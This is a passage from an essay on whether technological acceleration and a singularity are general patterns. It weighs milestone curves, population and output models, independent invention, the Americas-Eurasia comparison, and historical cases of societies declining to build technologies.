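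The dates are also rough. Modis explains that each of his dates is usually the average for a cluster of events, which makes some look too recent. His list puts the asteroid collision that killed the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years ago, whereas Panov puts their extinction at 66 million.

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about both Modis's and Panov's lists until he saw how closely their curves agreed. The two men had worked independently, and Korotayev found that they shared no sources. Their lists differ in length, and only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both. The agreement between the curves is therefore good evidence against the idea that one compiler's quirks produced the pattern.

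But two compilers with different sources can still choose events in the same way. Suppose each wants to cover all of history and so picks events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, each 2.67 times more recent than the one before. An event x years ago is then followed by one x/2.67 years ago. The gap is about 0.63x years, so the frequency of milestones is about 1.6/x. Whatever happened between the events, this spacing produces a hyperbola with β equal to 1 and C not far from Korotayev's values, and its limit is the year from which the compiler counts back.

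Logarithmic scales make the agreement look even better. Panov's chart covers times from billions of years to decades, about eight powers of ten, so a gap that is wrong by a factor of three moves by only about 6% of the chart's height. Panov notes that any of his dates could shift by up to 30% without affecting the analysis. A curve that accounts for more than 99% of the variation is therefore much less impressive here than it would be in a laboratory experiment.

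Measured quantities are better evidence of acceleration than hand-picked events. Chaisson's measure, power per kilogram, rose about thirtyfold between the first fish and the birds, over hundreds of millions of years. For human societies, it rose by a similar factor in roughly the last ten thousand years. The first figure covers only metabolism, while the second covers all the energy people use, but they suggest that change has become faster, and that the acceleration isn't just an effect of recent changes being easier to remember. They don't support a precise law, let alone a date for the singularity.

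### What happened on the predicted dates

The best-known limit date comes from a study of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population since the year 1 had closely followed N = C/(t* − t), the same kind of hyperbola. They estimated the limit, t*, as 13 November 2026. Korotayev's rounded version of the formula gives a population of about 3.8 billion for 1970, which is close to the real figure, but about 31 billion for 2020, when the real figure was less than 8 billion. The curve stopped fitting in the early 1970s, and the limit date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive.

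Other predicted dates have passed too. According to Korotayev, the historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 that the limit would come in 1921 or, by another method, in 2025. Later estimates were 1981, from another list of milestones; 2004, from Panov; and 2005, from world economic output. Korotayev's own dates of 2027 and 2029 are still to come.

Korotayev does not expect anything to become infinite then. He thinks such a limit marks a turning point after which change gradually slows down, and that the slowdown had already begun by the 1970s. This is clearly correct for population, but the formula did not predict it. Kurzweil looks at the same curve and expects a rupture in history, while Korotayev expects calmer times, so the curve itself gives no reason to prefer either view.

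Modis also expects a slowdown, because he thinks that every real case of exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve, as *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* explains, comes from a law in which growth depends both on the amount there is already and on the amount still to come. With a ceiling K, the equation is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

While x is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Near the ceiling, that factor and the growth rate both approach zero. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, calculates that a curve starts to look explosive no later than about 13% of the way to its ceiling. If so, a quantity that has just begun to look explosive could still grow nearly eightfold or more.

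Kurzweil replies that a new method of computing takes over whenever an old one levels off, as integrated circuits did from transistors. He accepts that the matter and energy available for computing will eventually run short, though not this century. He and Modis therefore disagree mainly about when growth will level off. An S-curve that flattened out far above human intelligence would still be enough for a singularity in Vinge's sense.

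Modis has tried to test the two curves against recent history. In 2013 Modis wrote that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. His later *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* found that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. But the result depends on which events the compiler counts as milestones. Another compiler might have included the revival of deep learning in the 2010s, or the public's adoption of language models, which began about ten years before the S-curve's predicted date.

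S-curves do not always predict well either. Fisher and Severini recount that in 2005 Modis fitted one to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. An S-curve makes sense for a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, but fitting one to technology as a whole assumes a ceiling, and nobody knows whether there is one.

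### Tests on population and output

Economists have asked whether the acceleration has a cause that could continue. The economist Michael Kremer proposed one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people means more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. So if each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves faster in a larger population. For most of history, better technology raised the number of people the land could feed, and population grew to match. Population growth is then proportional to the square of population:

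dN/dt = N²/C

If the percentage by which population grows each year doubles whenever population doubles, population follows von Foerster's hyperbola. Kremer compared growth rates with population size from one million BC onwards and found that larger populations grew faster until recent decades.

This mechanism explains both the curve and why it stopped. As people became richer, they began to have fewer children, so better technology no longer produced a matching increase in the number of inventors, and the feedback loop broke. The curve had fit the data for thousands of years, but that did not guarantee it would continue, because it depended on how many children people had rather than on any general property of evolution.

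Korotayev describes calculations by Alexey Fomin that seem to connect population with the milestones. Population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's transitions and the next, close to Panov's 2.67. But if population follows a hyperbola with about the same limit date, it must grow by a factor of 2.67 whenever the time left shrinks by that factor. Any dates spaced this way would give the same result, even if nothing important had happened on them.

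In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a growth model to estimates since 10,000 BC of gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. The model, which allows for good and bad luck, gave a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. Roodman did not take infinity literally, but he saw the result as a reason to doubt that growth will remain as steady as most economists assume.

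In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel replied that the early figures are too unreliable to support this conclusion. Nobody measured the world's population or output in 5000 BC, and the estimates for most of the period before 1500 are largely guesswork. He also thought the data might fit a few separate jumps in growth, such as those that came with farming and industry, just as well as a continuous acceleration. If there were only a few jumps, each could have had its own causes, and the next need not arrive on any schedule.

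Machines could restore Kremer's feedback loop. A richer society doesn't have more children, but it can build more computers, and if computers could do research, output would once again increase the number of inventors. This is a serious reason to think growth might accelerate again, but it depends on what AI can do, not on past growth. The argument also requires that new ideas not become harder to find too quickly. Fisher and Severini cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, a society would have to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain the same pace of progress.

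### A dispute about how to read history

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements like these, more than technical ones, divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it. Kurzweil and Modis, for example, reached opposite conclusions even though much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis. Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures, in which innovations appear faster than bottlenecks, more slowly, or at about the same rate. In their view, which future to expect is one of three questions that nobody can settle by scientific proof.

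This is true of the milestone charts but not of the whole debate. Whether an AI system can complete a particular research project is a technical question that people can answer by measurement, without a theory of history. But such measurements can't show how far the trend will continue, and Fisher and Severini have a point there.

They also suggest that belief in a trend can help bring it about. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Adams found his law of acceleration partly in the rate at which people mined coal, which did not depend on the miners having heard of the law. But a company that spends billions of dollars on computers because it expects progress to continue is helping to cause that progress. The resulting acceleration is evidence of what investors believe as well as of how technology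 develops.

### One planet's record

Even if better data showed a perfect hyperbola from the first cells to the present, it would describe the history of only one planet. Panov's 19 transitions are points along a single path, no more independent than 19 measurements of the same child's height.

Charts of historical milestones also have a selection bias. Nobody draws them on planets where life remained bacterial, or where a clever species kept the same tools for a million years. Whether 90% of planets with life accelerated until they had computers or only one in a thousand did, anyone plotting milestones on a computer would live on a planet that succeeded, and would find a series of steps leading up to computers.

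A perfect fit would at least show that such acceleration is possible, and that about four billion years can be long enough for it. It might also suggest what to look for elsewhere. For instance, Panov's idea that life spread between planets implies that living things throughout the Galaxy share the same basic chemistry, which astronomers may one day be able to check. In a later chapter, Panov applies his evolutionary approach to alien civilisations, but warns that extending a pattern this way can only suggest hypotheses.

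We could infer more about other planets from the cause of acceleration on Earth than from its growth curve. If technology accelerated here because larger populations produced more inventors, it should accelerate wherever a species shares its inventions and uses them to support more inventors, and it should do so more slowly where inventors are few. Kremer tested the second prediction on Earth. After the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. By about 1500, the larger regions had denser populations and more advanced technology, and Tasmania, the smallest, had the simplest tools. All four regions were inhabited by humans, so the comparison cannot show what another species would do. But it suggests that on a planet with little habitable land, a species' technology might accelerate too slowly for anyone there to notice.

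## Do separate societies arrive at the same technologies?

Earth has had only one history of technology, but parts of it ran separately. The Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for about 11,000 years, and inventors in different countries have often worked on the same problem without knowing of each other. If these separate groups developed the same technologies in much the same order, that order probably comes from the physical world, and another species might follow it too. If they developed different ones, perhaps few species would take the route from stone tools to computers.

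### Inventions with more than one inventor

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. One of their examples is the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kevin Kelly, *Convergence*, 2010).

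The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. Scientists usually stop working on a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it, so the second discovery never happens. Kelly gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions after seeing that several others had begun to pursue them.

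This makes Merton's claim hard to refute, since any discovery with a single author might have been a multiple if news of the first success had not stopped others from finishing their work. Discoveries that their first author kept private provide a partial test, because nobody could copy them or abandon their own work after hearing of them. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, including early forms of Coulomb's law and Ohm's law, and others later made the same discoveries.

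Two inventors' methods for extracting aluminium match unusually closely. The metal is abundant in the Earth's crust, but it bonds so strongly with oxygen that for decades chemists could extract it only at great expense. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, found the same solution. They dissolved aluminium oxide, which melts only above 2,000 °C, in molten cryolite, a mineral that melts at about 1,000 °C, then used an electric current to separate the metal from the oxygen. Barnett and colleagues note that neither man knew of the other's work. Héroult applied for an American patent first, but American law then favoured the first person to invent something, and Hall could prove that he had produced aluminium in February, two months before Héroult's French patent application.

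Examples like this show that multiple invention happens, but not how often. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) looked for rival efforts behind about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found some in 105 cases (55%), counting failed attempts and written proposals if they could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases (38%), at least two efforts succeeded or came close. The rate hardly varied between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as the process for hardening rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. He admits that many of the classifications were judgement calls.

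### How many discoveries does everyone miss?

Repeated discovery looks like a sign of inevitability, but chance alone would also produce it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 with a tree bearing a thousand apples and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples attract two or three hands, and many attract none. If μ is the average number of hands per apple, the probability that a given apple attracts exactly k hands is approximately

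P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. Here μ is 1. The table compares the result with Merton's list of multiple discoveries.

| Times discovered | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Number on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |

In the Poisson model, about 26% of discoveries are made more than once, enough to fill a long list, but 37% are never made. The psychologist Dean Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, reports that the model accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He concludes that there must be "a large proportion of total failures", and that scientific and technical progress is therefore largely indeterminate.

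Kelly cites Simonton's work for nearly the opposite conclusion. He infers from the same curve that inventors are interchangeable, and that inventions are therefore inevitable. The model supports the first claim much better than the second. In the model, it doesn't matter who makes a particular invention, but more than a third of the possible inventions remain unmade.

The missing third is inferred from the shape of the rest of the distribution, because nobody can count undiscovered things. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is μ/3, so Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles put μ at about 0.85, which means that 43% of discoveries went unmade. Simonton thinks the lists leave out many discoveries, particularly those with only a few discoverers. If they mostly leave out doubles, the real μ is lower and the missing share is higher.

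The model also wrongly treats every discovery as equally easy to find and equally attractive. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews research on ordinary scientific work and finds that only about 2–3% of papers report something another team discovers at about the same time. For American patents the figure may be as low as 0.02%. But important problems attract more people. In structural biology, for example, far more groups work on the proteins that seem most likely to earn citations. This probably explains most of the difference between Clancy's rates and Potter's, since Potter looked only at famous inventions.

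Clancy calculates how likely a discovery is to remain unmade if its original discoverer gives up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does within 20 years. For an important discovery with a yearly chance of 10%, that falls to 12%. He concludes that the main body of human knowledge is fairly robust to losing individual discoverers, but that smaller discoveries are not. The discoveries most likely to be lost are those whose importance only becomes clear afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

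Given enough time, though, a species may make even the discoveries that are unlikely in any one year. If the chance of a discovery is 2.5% a year, the chance that nobody makes it within 200 years is only about 0.6%. Similarly, 37% of Price's apples are left after one round of picking by a thousand people, but a second thousand would reduce that to 14%. Simonton's indeterminacy is therefore a strong objection to claims about what people will invent by a certain date, but a weak one to claims about what they will invent eventually. It is a strong objection to both if a society stops looking, or if missing a discovery sends research in a direction that is hard to reverse.

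### What simultaneous inventors have in common

The calculations above treat inventors as independent, but inventors usually belong to one scientific community and sell to the same customers. Merton (1963) writes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that scientists who make the same discovery far apart are responding to "much the same social and intellectual forces". Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Héroult had read a French chemist's book on aluminium as a boy, and Hall had learned about the metal from a professor who had studied chemistry in Germany. Both men also worked just after dynamos had made strong electric currents cheap.

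Hall and Héroult's simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that their process for making aluminium did not depend on either man, but poor evidence that a society with different science would have found it, because both men came from the same society. Even a hundred simultaneous inventions in nineteenth-century Europe and America would be evidence about only one civilisation.

War sometimes separates scientists who had been in contact. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries independently found a formula for working out when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. However, they had all started from the same pre-war physics. According to Kelly, four of the six ignored the formula as merely theoretical, so having the same knowledge did not lead the teams to use it in the same way.

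Longer separations allow more divergence. Clancy describes a study which found that scientists' citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% during the First World War, and that the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, a few decades of partial separation led Soviet and American mathematicians to develop different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said in 1990 that a Soviet colleague had helped him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, after no one he asked in America could help. This does not show that either side lacked important ideas, and Clancy suggests that the most important ones may have crossed the border or arisen independently on both sides.

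### The Americas and Eurasia

The best natural experiment lasted much longer. People reached the Americas from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, and rising seas covered the land bridge about 11,000 years ago. At that time, nobody on either side had cities, writing or smelted metal. The two populations then developed separately until 1492, except for a few brief encounters such as the Norse voyages to Newfoundland. The archaeological dates are rough, and new finds may well change some of them.

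| Development | Western Eurasia | The Americas |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticated crops | About 8500 BC | About 8000 BC |
| Copper smelting | About 5000 BC | First millennium BC |
| States | About 3500 BC | About 300 BC, perhaps earlier |
| Wheeled vehicles | About 3500 BC | None before contact |
| Writing | About 3300 BC | About 500 BC, perhaps earlier |
| Widespread iron smelting | After 1200 BC | None before contact |

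People on both sides of the ocean developed farming, states and writing without inheriting them from a common source. Kelly reports a consensus that people invented agriculture six separate times. He also describes how hunters in the Amazon and in Southeast Asia independently invented the blowgun, including the poisoned darts and an odd stance with both hands near the mouth. A long tube is hard to hold steady, so the hunters move its far end in small circles and blow as it passes the target. Physics allows few good ways to use a blowgun, and hunters on another planet would plausibly find the same ones.

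Timing converged much less. The first crops appeared within perhaps a thousand years of each other, but states and writing came roughly three thousand years later in the Americas. This was partly because the wild ancestor of maize has tiny ears with a few hard kernels, and farmers needed thousands of years to turn it into a crop that could feed a city. Such a delay matters little to a species that keeps its technology for a million years, but it is far longer than humans have had computers, and a catastrophe might occur in the meantime.

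Societies also developed technologies in different orders. In western Eurasia, metalworking came before writing. In Mexico, writing came about a thousand years before metalworking, and the Maya built great cities with stone tools. The Incas governed an empire of perhaps ten million people with bronze but no writing in the usual sense, and kept records on knotted cords. The order is fixed only where one technology physically requires another, as bronze requires smelting.

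Kelly thinks prehistoric technologies appeared in nearly the same order everywhere. He took 53 innovations that the archaeologist John Troeng had identified in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia (counted as one region), and compared the sequences in which they appeared. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfect match, and it was still 0.85 with the Americas included. But Kelly's sequence starts with stone flakes and fire, which the first Americans brought with them from Asia, and sewing almost certainly came the same way, so these cannot count as American inventions. The comparison also leaves out innovations that appeared in only one region, such as wheeled transport, which spread across Eurasia and parts of Africa but never arose in the Americas.

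Barnett and colleagues rely on a comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish who met them in 1519. They say both had irrigation, street grids, zero, cotton clothing, currency, monumental buildings, a hereditary nobility and standing professional armies. Most of this is right, and the resemblance is hard to explain without some kind of convergence. But zero is much better documented among the Maya than the Aztecs, and most Aztec soldiers were commoners called up for a campaign. The Spanish also hadn't invented much of what they had on the list. Their zero came from India by way of the Arabs, so the comparison is really between the Aztecs and the whole of Eurasia.

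The list also omits the steel, guns, printed books, ocean-going ships and carts that the Spanish had in 1519 and the people of Mexico did not. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, but in Mexico it is known only from small clay animals, which may have been toys. Someone there had thought of the wheel, but there was no animal large enough to pull a cart. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility. In Mexico the wheel was technically possible but had no market. Kelly's claim that people discovered steel independently on four continents is also wrong about the Americas, where nobody smelted iron before Europeans arrived.

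So the experiment is good evidence for convergence on farming and states, and some evidence for convergence on writing. It provides no evidence about anything later, because the Spanish conquest ended it. Two landmasses are also a very small sample, and a third, Australia, did not follow the pattern. People had lived there for about 50,000 years when British colonists arrived in 1788, but it had no states, writing or metalworking. Its small population may explain this. Even so, tens of thousands of years of human ingenuity do not guarantee the developments in the first few rows of the table, let alone computers.

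How much convergence one sees also depends on how abstractly one describes an invention. Kelly counts 23 people who invented electric light bulbs before Edison. Their bulbs had different filaments, shapes and voltages, and he concludes that the bulb was inevitable although no particular design was. The same may be true of thinking machines, since many societies might end up with something that fits the description "a machine that reasons better than its makers". But a sufficiently vague description fits almost anything. "Information storage", for example, covers both writing on clay and records on knotted cords, although only the first gave historians the *Epic of Gilgamesh*.

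### An industrial revolution that began once

Industrialisation is the one transition between farming states and computers that happened independently only once on Earth. Sustained industrial growth began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and every country that industrialised later could learn from the British example. This transition is part of the earliest link in the chain from cumulative toolmaking to superintelligence, so if it was a fluke, a singularity is unlikely to be a general pattern, whatever happens in AI laboratories.

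Those who think the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen can point out that an event of this kind can only begin once. British machines reached Belgium, France and the United States within decades, long before any distant society could have industrialised independently, so we should expect a single origin even if several societies were on their way. There is also evidence that the steam engine did not depend on one person. Once seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that the atmosphere exerts a strong pressure, several people tried to put it to work. Denis Papin, a Frenchman working in Germany, described a piston driven by condensing steam in 1690, Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in England in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen had a practical engine at work by 1712. Potter found a similar pattern in farm machinery, with more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper in England and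 Scotland between 1786 and 1831.

But Papin, Savery and Newcomen all worked in north-western Europe. Their example suggests that Europe could have developed the steam engine even if any one of them had been missing, though it provides little evidence about whether China or Peru would have developed one.

The economic historian Robert Allen gives the best-known argument that the Industrial Revolution depended on local conditions. British wages were high and British coal was very cheap, so it paid to replace workers with machines that burned fuel. Newcomen's steam engine wasted so much heat that it was worth running almost only at coal mines, where fuel cost next to nothing. Decades of use there gave engineers time to make it economical elsewhere. Allen also calculated that buying a spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, returned about 38% a year in England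 and 2.5% in France. In India, someone could have built a jenny but would have lost money on it.

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute Allen's figures. They have argued from records of hand-spinners' pay that English spinning wages were low, which would make saving labour a weaker motive than Allen believed. The argument about coal does not depend on spinners' wages, though, and the Chinese record makes it plausible that a society can have the prerequisites for industrialisation for a very long time without industrialising. Ironworkers in northern China were burning coal on a large scale in the eleventh century, and a Chinese treatise of 1313 describes a water-powered spinning machine. China also had printing, large markets and a population far bigger than Britain's, yet it did not industrialise in the following four centuries.

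These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Allen explains why industrialisation started in Britain in the eighteenth century, but someone who accepts his whole explanation could still expect that, without Britain, it would have started near another coalfield a few centuries later. It is harder to say how far that reasoning extends beyond Earth, because nearly every place in Allen's account had access to the same planet's fossil fuels. On a planet where no great forests had been buried, or where the coal lay too deep to mine with picks, early engines might never have been worth running. Its inhabitants might eventually industrialise using water power and charcoal instead, but no human society has shown that this is possible.

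### Computing power and the ideas that suit it

AI seems an easier case, because its prerequisites are recent and well documented. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports a survey in which Potter, with help from the AI model Claude, examined whether people could have made many inventions earlier. Mostly they could not, which implies that useful technologies tend to arrive soon after they become possible. The aeroplane, for instance, had to wait for an engine powerful enough for its weight. Barnett and colleagues present GPT-4 as another such case, since they estimate that the necessary computing power had existed for only about two years when OpenAI trained it.

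Surveys of this kind can only include inventions that somebody made. They leave out any useful device that people could have built in 1900 but still haven't thought of, so the average delay looks shorter than it is. GPT-4 is also only one example, and Lovely estimates that GPT-2 came more than a decade after the computing power for it was available.

Using Nvidia's revenue to estimate when GPT-4 became possible has a further problem. By 2020 many of Nvidia's customers were buying chips for AI because neural networks had already proved successful, so the supply of computing power was partly a result of the AI work it was supposed to make possible. A society with equally good engineers but little interest in neural networks would have bought fewer of these chips, and the same method would give a later date for when GPT-4 became possible there. The two-year gap is therefore good evidence that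 a society already committed to large models will build them promptly, but little evidence of how long a society takes to become committed.

Rival laboratories provide better evidence that no single company was essential. Google and Anthropic had models comparable to GPT-4 within about a year of its release in March 2023. But like Hall and Héroult, the companies drew on shared knowledge. They all used the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had published in 2017, and ran it on similar chips. Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI.

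The computer itself has a somewhat more independent history. Konrad Zuse had a working programmable binary machine in Germany in 1941, and Kelly writes that it went unnoticed in Britain and the United States for decades. Charles Babbage had designed a programmable computer out of brass gears in the 1830s but never completed it. Hardware delayed working computers by a century, until Zuse and his American counterparts could build them at about the same time from electrical parts that had become common in telephone exchanges.

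In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker builds on Babbage's example to argue that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main case is deep learning. Researchers had the main algorithms by the late 1980s but lacked suitable parallel hardware until they adopted graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with two processors and four graphics chips.

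The breakthrough depended on the video game industry, which is evidence for contingency, certainly in timing at least. If nobody had enjoyed video games, chips of this kind would have been a much smaller business, and neural networks might have made little progress for another decade or two. This is one of Clancy's fragile ideas, those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. Few of the engineers improving game graphics thought they were working on artificial intelligence.

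A longer delay is harder to argue for. Weather forecasting, film-making, engineering and weapons research all need huge numbers of similar calculations, so a civilisation without games would have had other reasons to build parallel chips. By the mid-2000s, makers of general processors were also running out of ways to speed up a single stream of calculations and were adding more cores instead. Accidents matter least when several routes lead to the same kind of hardware, as they did here.

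Hooker's argument applies more strongly to which kind of AI a society builds. Once an approach has won, companies design their next chips for it, so alternatives run slowly on those chips and look worse than they are. She warns that this makes it increasingly costly to pursue other approaches. If neural networks can lead all the way to superintelligence, the first lottery affected only when it arrives. But if they level off before then and a neglected method would have got there, a society could spend a long time improving the wrong kind of AI, and nobody in it could easily tell.

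## Can a civilisation decline to build superintelligence?

A society exercises technological restraint when it understands what a feasible and useful technology would do and decides not to develop it, rather than missing it by accident. If restraint over superintelligence could last, even a species that knew how to cause a singularity need not have one.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that anyone who fears a machine that could destroy humanity should at least consider not building it. Grace pointed out that people already hold back many valuable technologies for safety, including nuclear energy and parts of medical research. Maas, who studies law and AI, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he warns that many need much more analysis.

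### What people have given up

The table compares seven cases. The third column shows the benefit to whoever goes ahead, which can be much smaller than the benefit to the world.

| Technology | What people gave up | Benefit to whoever goes ahead | Substitutes | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Children who are genetic copies of someone | Small and slow | Ordinary reproduction, fertility treatment | About 30 years |
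| Civil nuclear power | New reactors, in some countries | Billions of dollars a year for a country | Coal, gas, hydropower, later wind and solar | Nearly 40 years in Italy |
| Nuclear weapons | A national arsenal, in most countries that considered one | Very large for a threatened state | A nuclear-armed ally, for some | Over 50 years, but nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Disease as a weapon | Doubtful | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Over 50 years, with serious cheating |
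| Strong encryption | Free export, under American controls | Large and immediate | None | Collapsed in the 1990s |
| Firearms in Japan | Most further development of guns | Small while the country was at peace | Swords and bows | About 250 years |
| Covid vaccine challenge trials | Infecting volunteers to test vaccines sooner | Unclear for the companies | Slower ordinary trials | Until other trials had succeeded |

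Scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team reported cloning monkeys in 2018. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. But few people want a clone, and a government that wanted a more talented population would have to wait decades for the children to grow up.

Countries lost more by giving up nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries which resisted it lost $1–10 billion and, because of coal smoke, 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Italy stopped using nuclear power after a referendum in 1987. The United States never banned it, but according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety regulation there made plants ten times as expensive to build. Such decisions can be reversed. In 2025 Belgium repealed its 2003 law to phase out nuclear power.

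Governments have decided against nuclear weapons more often than most people remember. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), in which Maas summarises his survey, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden and Switzerland gave up the idea, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built their own bombs, so roughly 70% of the programmes ended without one.

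Biological weapons show how a ban can fail in secret. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international treaty banning them took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, so other governments could not be sure what the Soviet Union was doing. Countries that did give up the weapons lost little, because disease acts slowly and can spread to the attacker's own troops.

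The American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In the 1990s it also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They also mention the prosecution of developers, but the best-known, Phil Zimmermann, was investigated for three years and never charged. But the export controls were decades old by then. They had worked fairly well when encryption required special equipment that few people bought, and failed once anyone could copy encryption software.

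Japan's case is the longest. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who united the country around 1600, restricted gunmaking, and the weapons hardly improved under their rule. Maas describes this as a 250-year ban on firearms, which is too strong, since farmers kept many guns to protect their crops. Still, Japan had been one of the world's heaviest users of guns, so the restrictions were a change of direction. They lasted while the country had a single government and little contact with foreign powers. American warships arrived in 1853, and within 15 years Japanese armies were fighting each other with imported rifles.

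In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month and saved at least 100,000 lives. But researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes the delay partly to ethics boards' incentives, since boards get blamed if they approve a trial that goes badly but not for the deaths that a rejected trial could have prevented.

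### Substitutes, slow payoffs and steering

Barnett and colleagues think that societies can hold back a technology only when they give up little by doing so. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because other fuels do much the same job at a similar price. Cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one human generation. They expect prevention to fail when a technology has no substitute and brings quick benefits. Their main example is nuclear weapons. They also cite British textile machinery, whose designs smugglers took abroad in the early nineteenth century despite an export ban.

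In *Technocalvinism*, Drago accuses technological determinists of treating technology as Calvin treated salvation, as something settled in advance for which nobody is to blame. Drago argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive and the form they take, a strategy known as differential technological development. For example, governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before they could compete with coal, and the United States reached the Moon decades before ordinary economic incentives would have taken anyone there. Drago also cites AI itself, since OpenAI started as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and Google published the design of the transformer when secrecy might have been more profitable.

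Like Mechanize, Drago has a product to sell, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person. The examples are good evidence against the claim that people will develop the same technologies in the same order whatever they choose. But in all three, people sped up the development of a technology, which doesn't imply that they could do without another for ever. Solar power has not led the world to give up coal, and if enthusiasts brought AI forward by decades, it would presumably have arrived decades later without them.

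Drago's objection that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable is harder to answer. Defenders of the thesis can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and deny that it was ever decisive if they don't. They can avoid this by judging how useful a technology would be, how quickly it would bring benefits and what could replace it before checking whether anyone built it.

On that test, most of the record does not help decide between the two sides. Cloning and biological weapons offer little to whoever goes ahead, and nuclear power has substitutes, so Barnett and colleagues would expect restraint in all three cases. They would also expect the controls on encryption to have failed, because encryption was immediately useful and had no substitute. Drago could accept all of this, since the view that people can sometimes steer technology allows for some bans to fail.

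Challenge trials look like a better counterexample because the payoff would have been enormous and come within months, but most of it would have gone to the public. AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of it, and considers this kind of doubt the biggest weakness in its case studies. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power. The refusal of challenge trials therefore shows that institutions can turn down something of great value to society, but not that they can stop a company or army from taking something of great value to itself.

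Nuclear weapons are the most useful test, and the result depends on whether one looks at single countries or the whole world. Taiwan had strong reasons to want a bomb, since it faced a much larger rival with nuclear weapons and its defence treaty with the United States had lapsed in 1980. Yet it ended its programme in 1988 because the United States insisted. This counts against the idea that nobody can prevent a decisive technology, though it took pressure from a stronger country that already had the weapon. No country can put the same pressure on both the United States and China.

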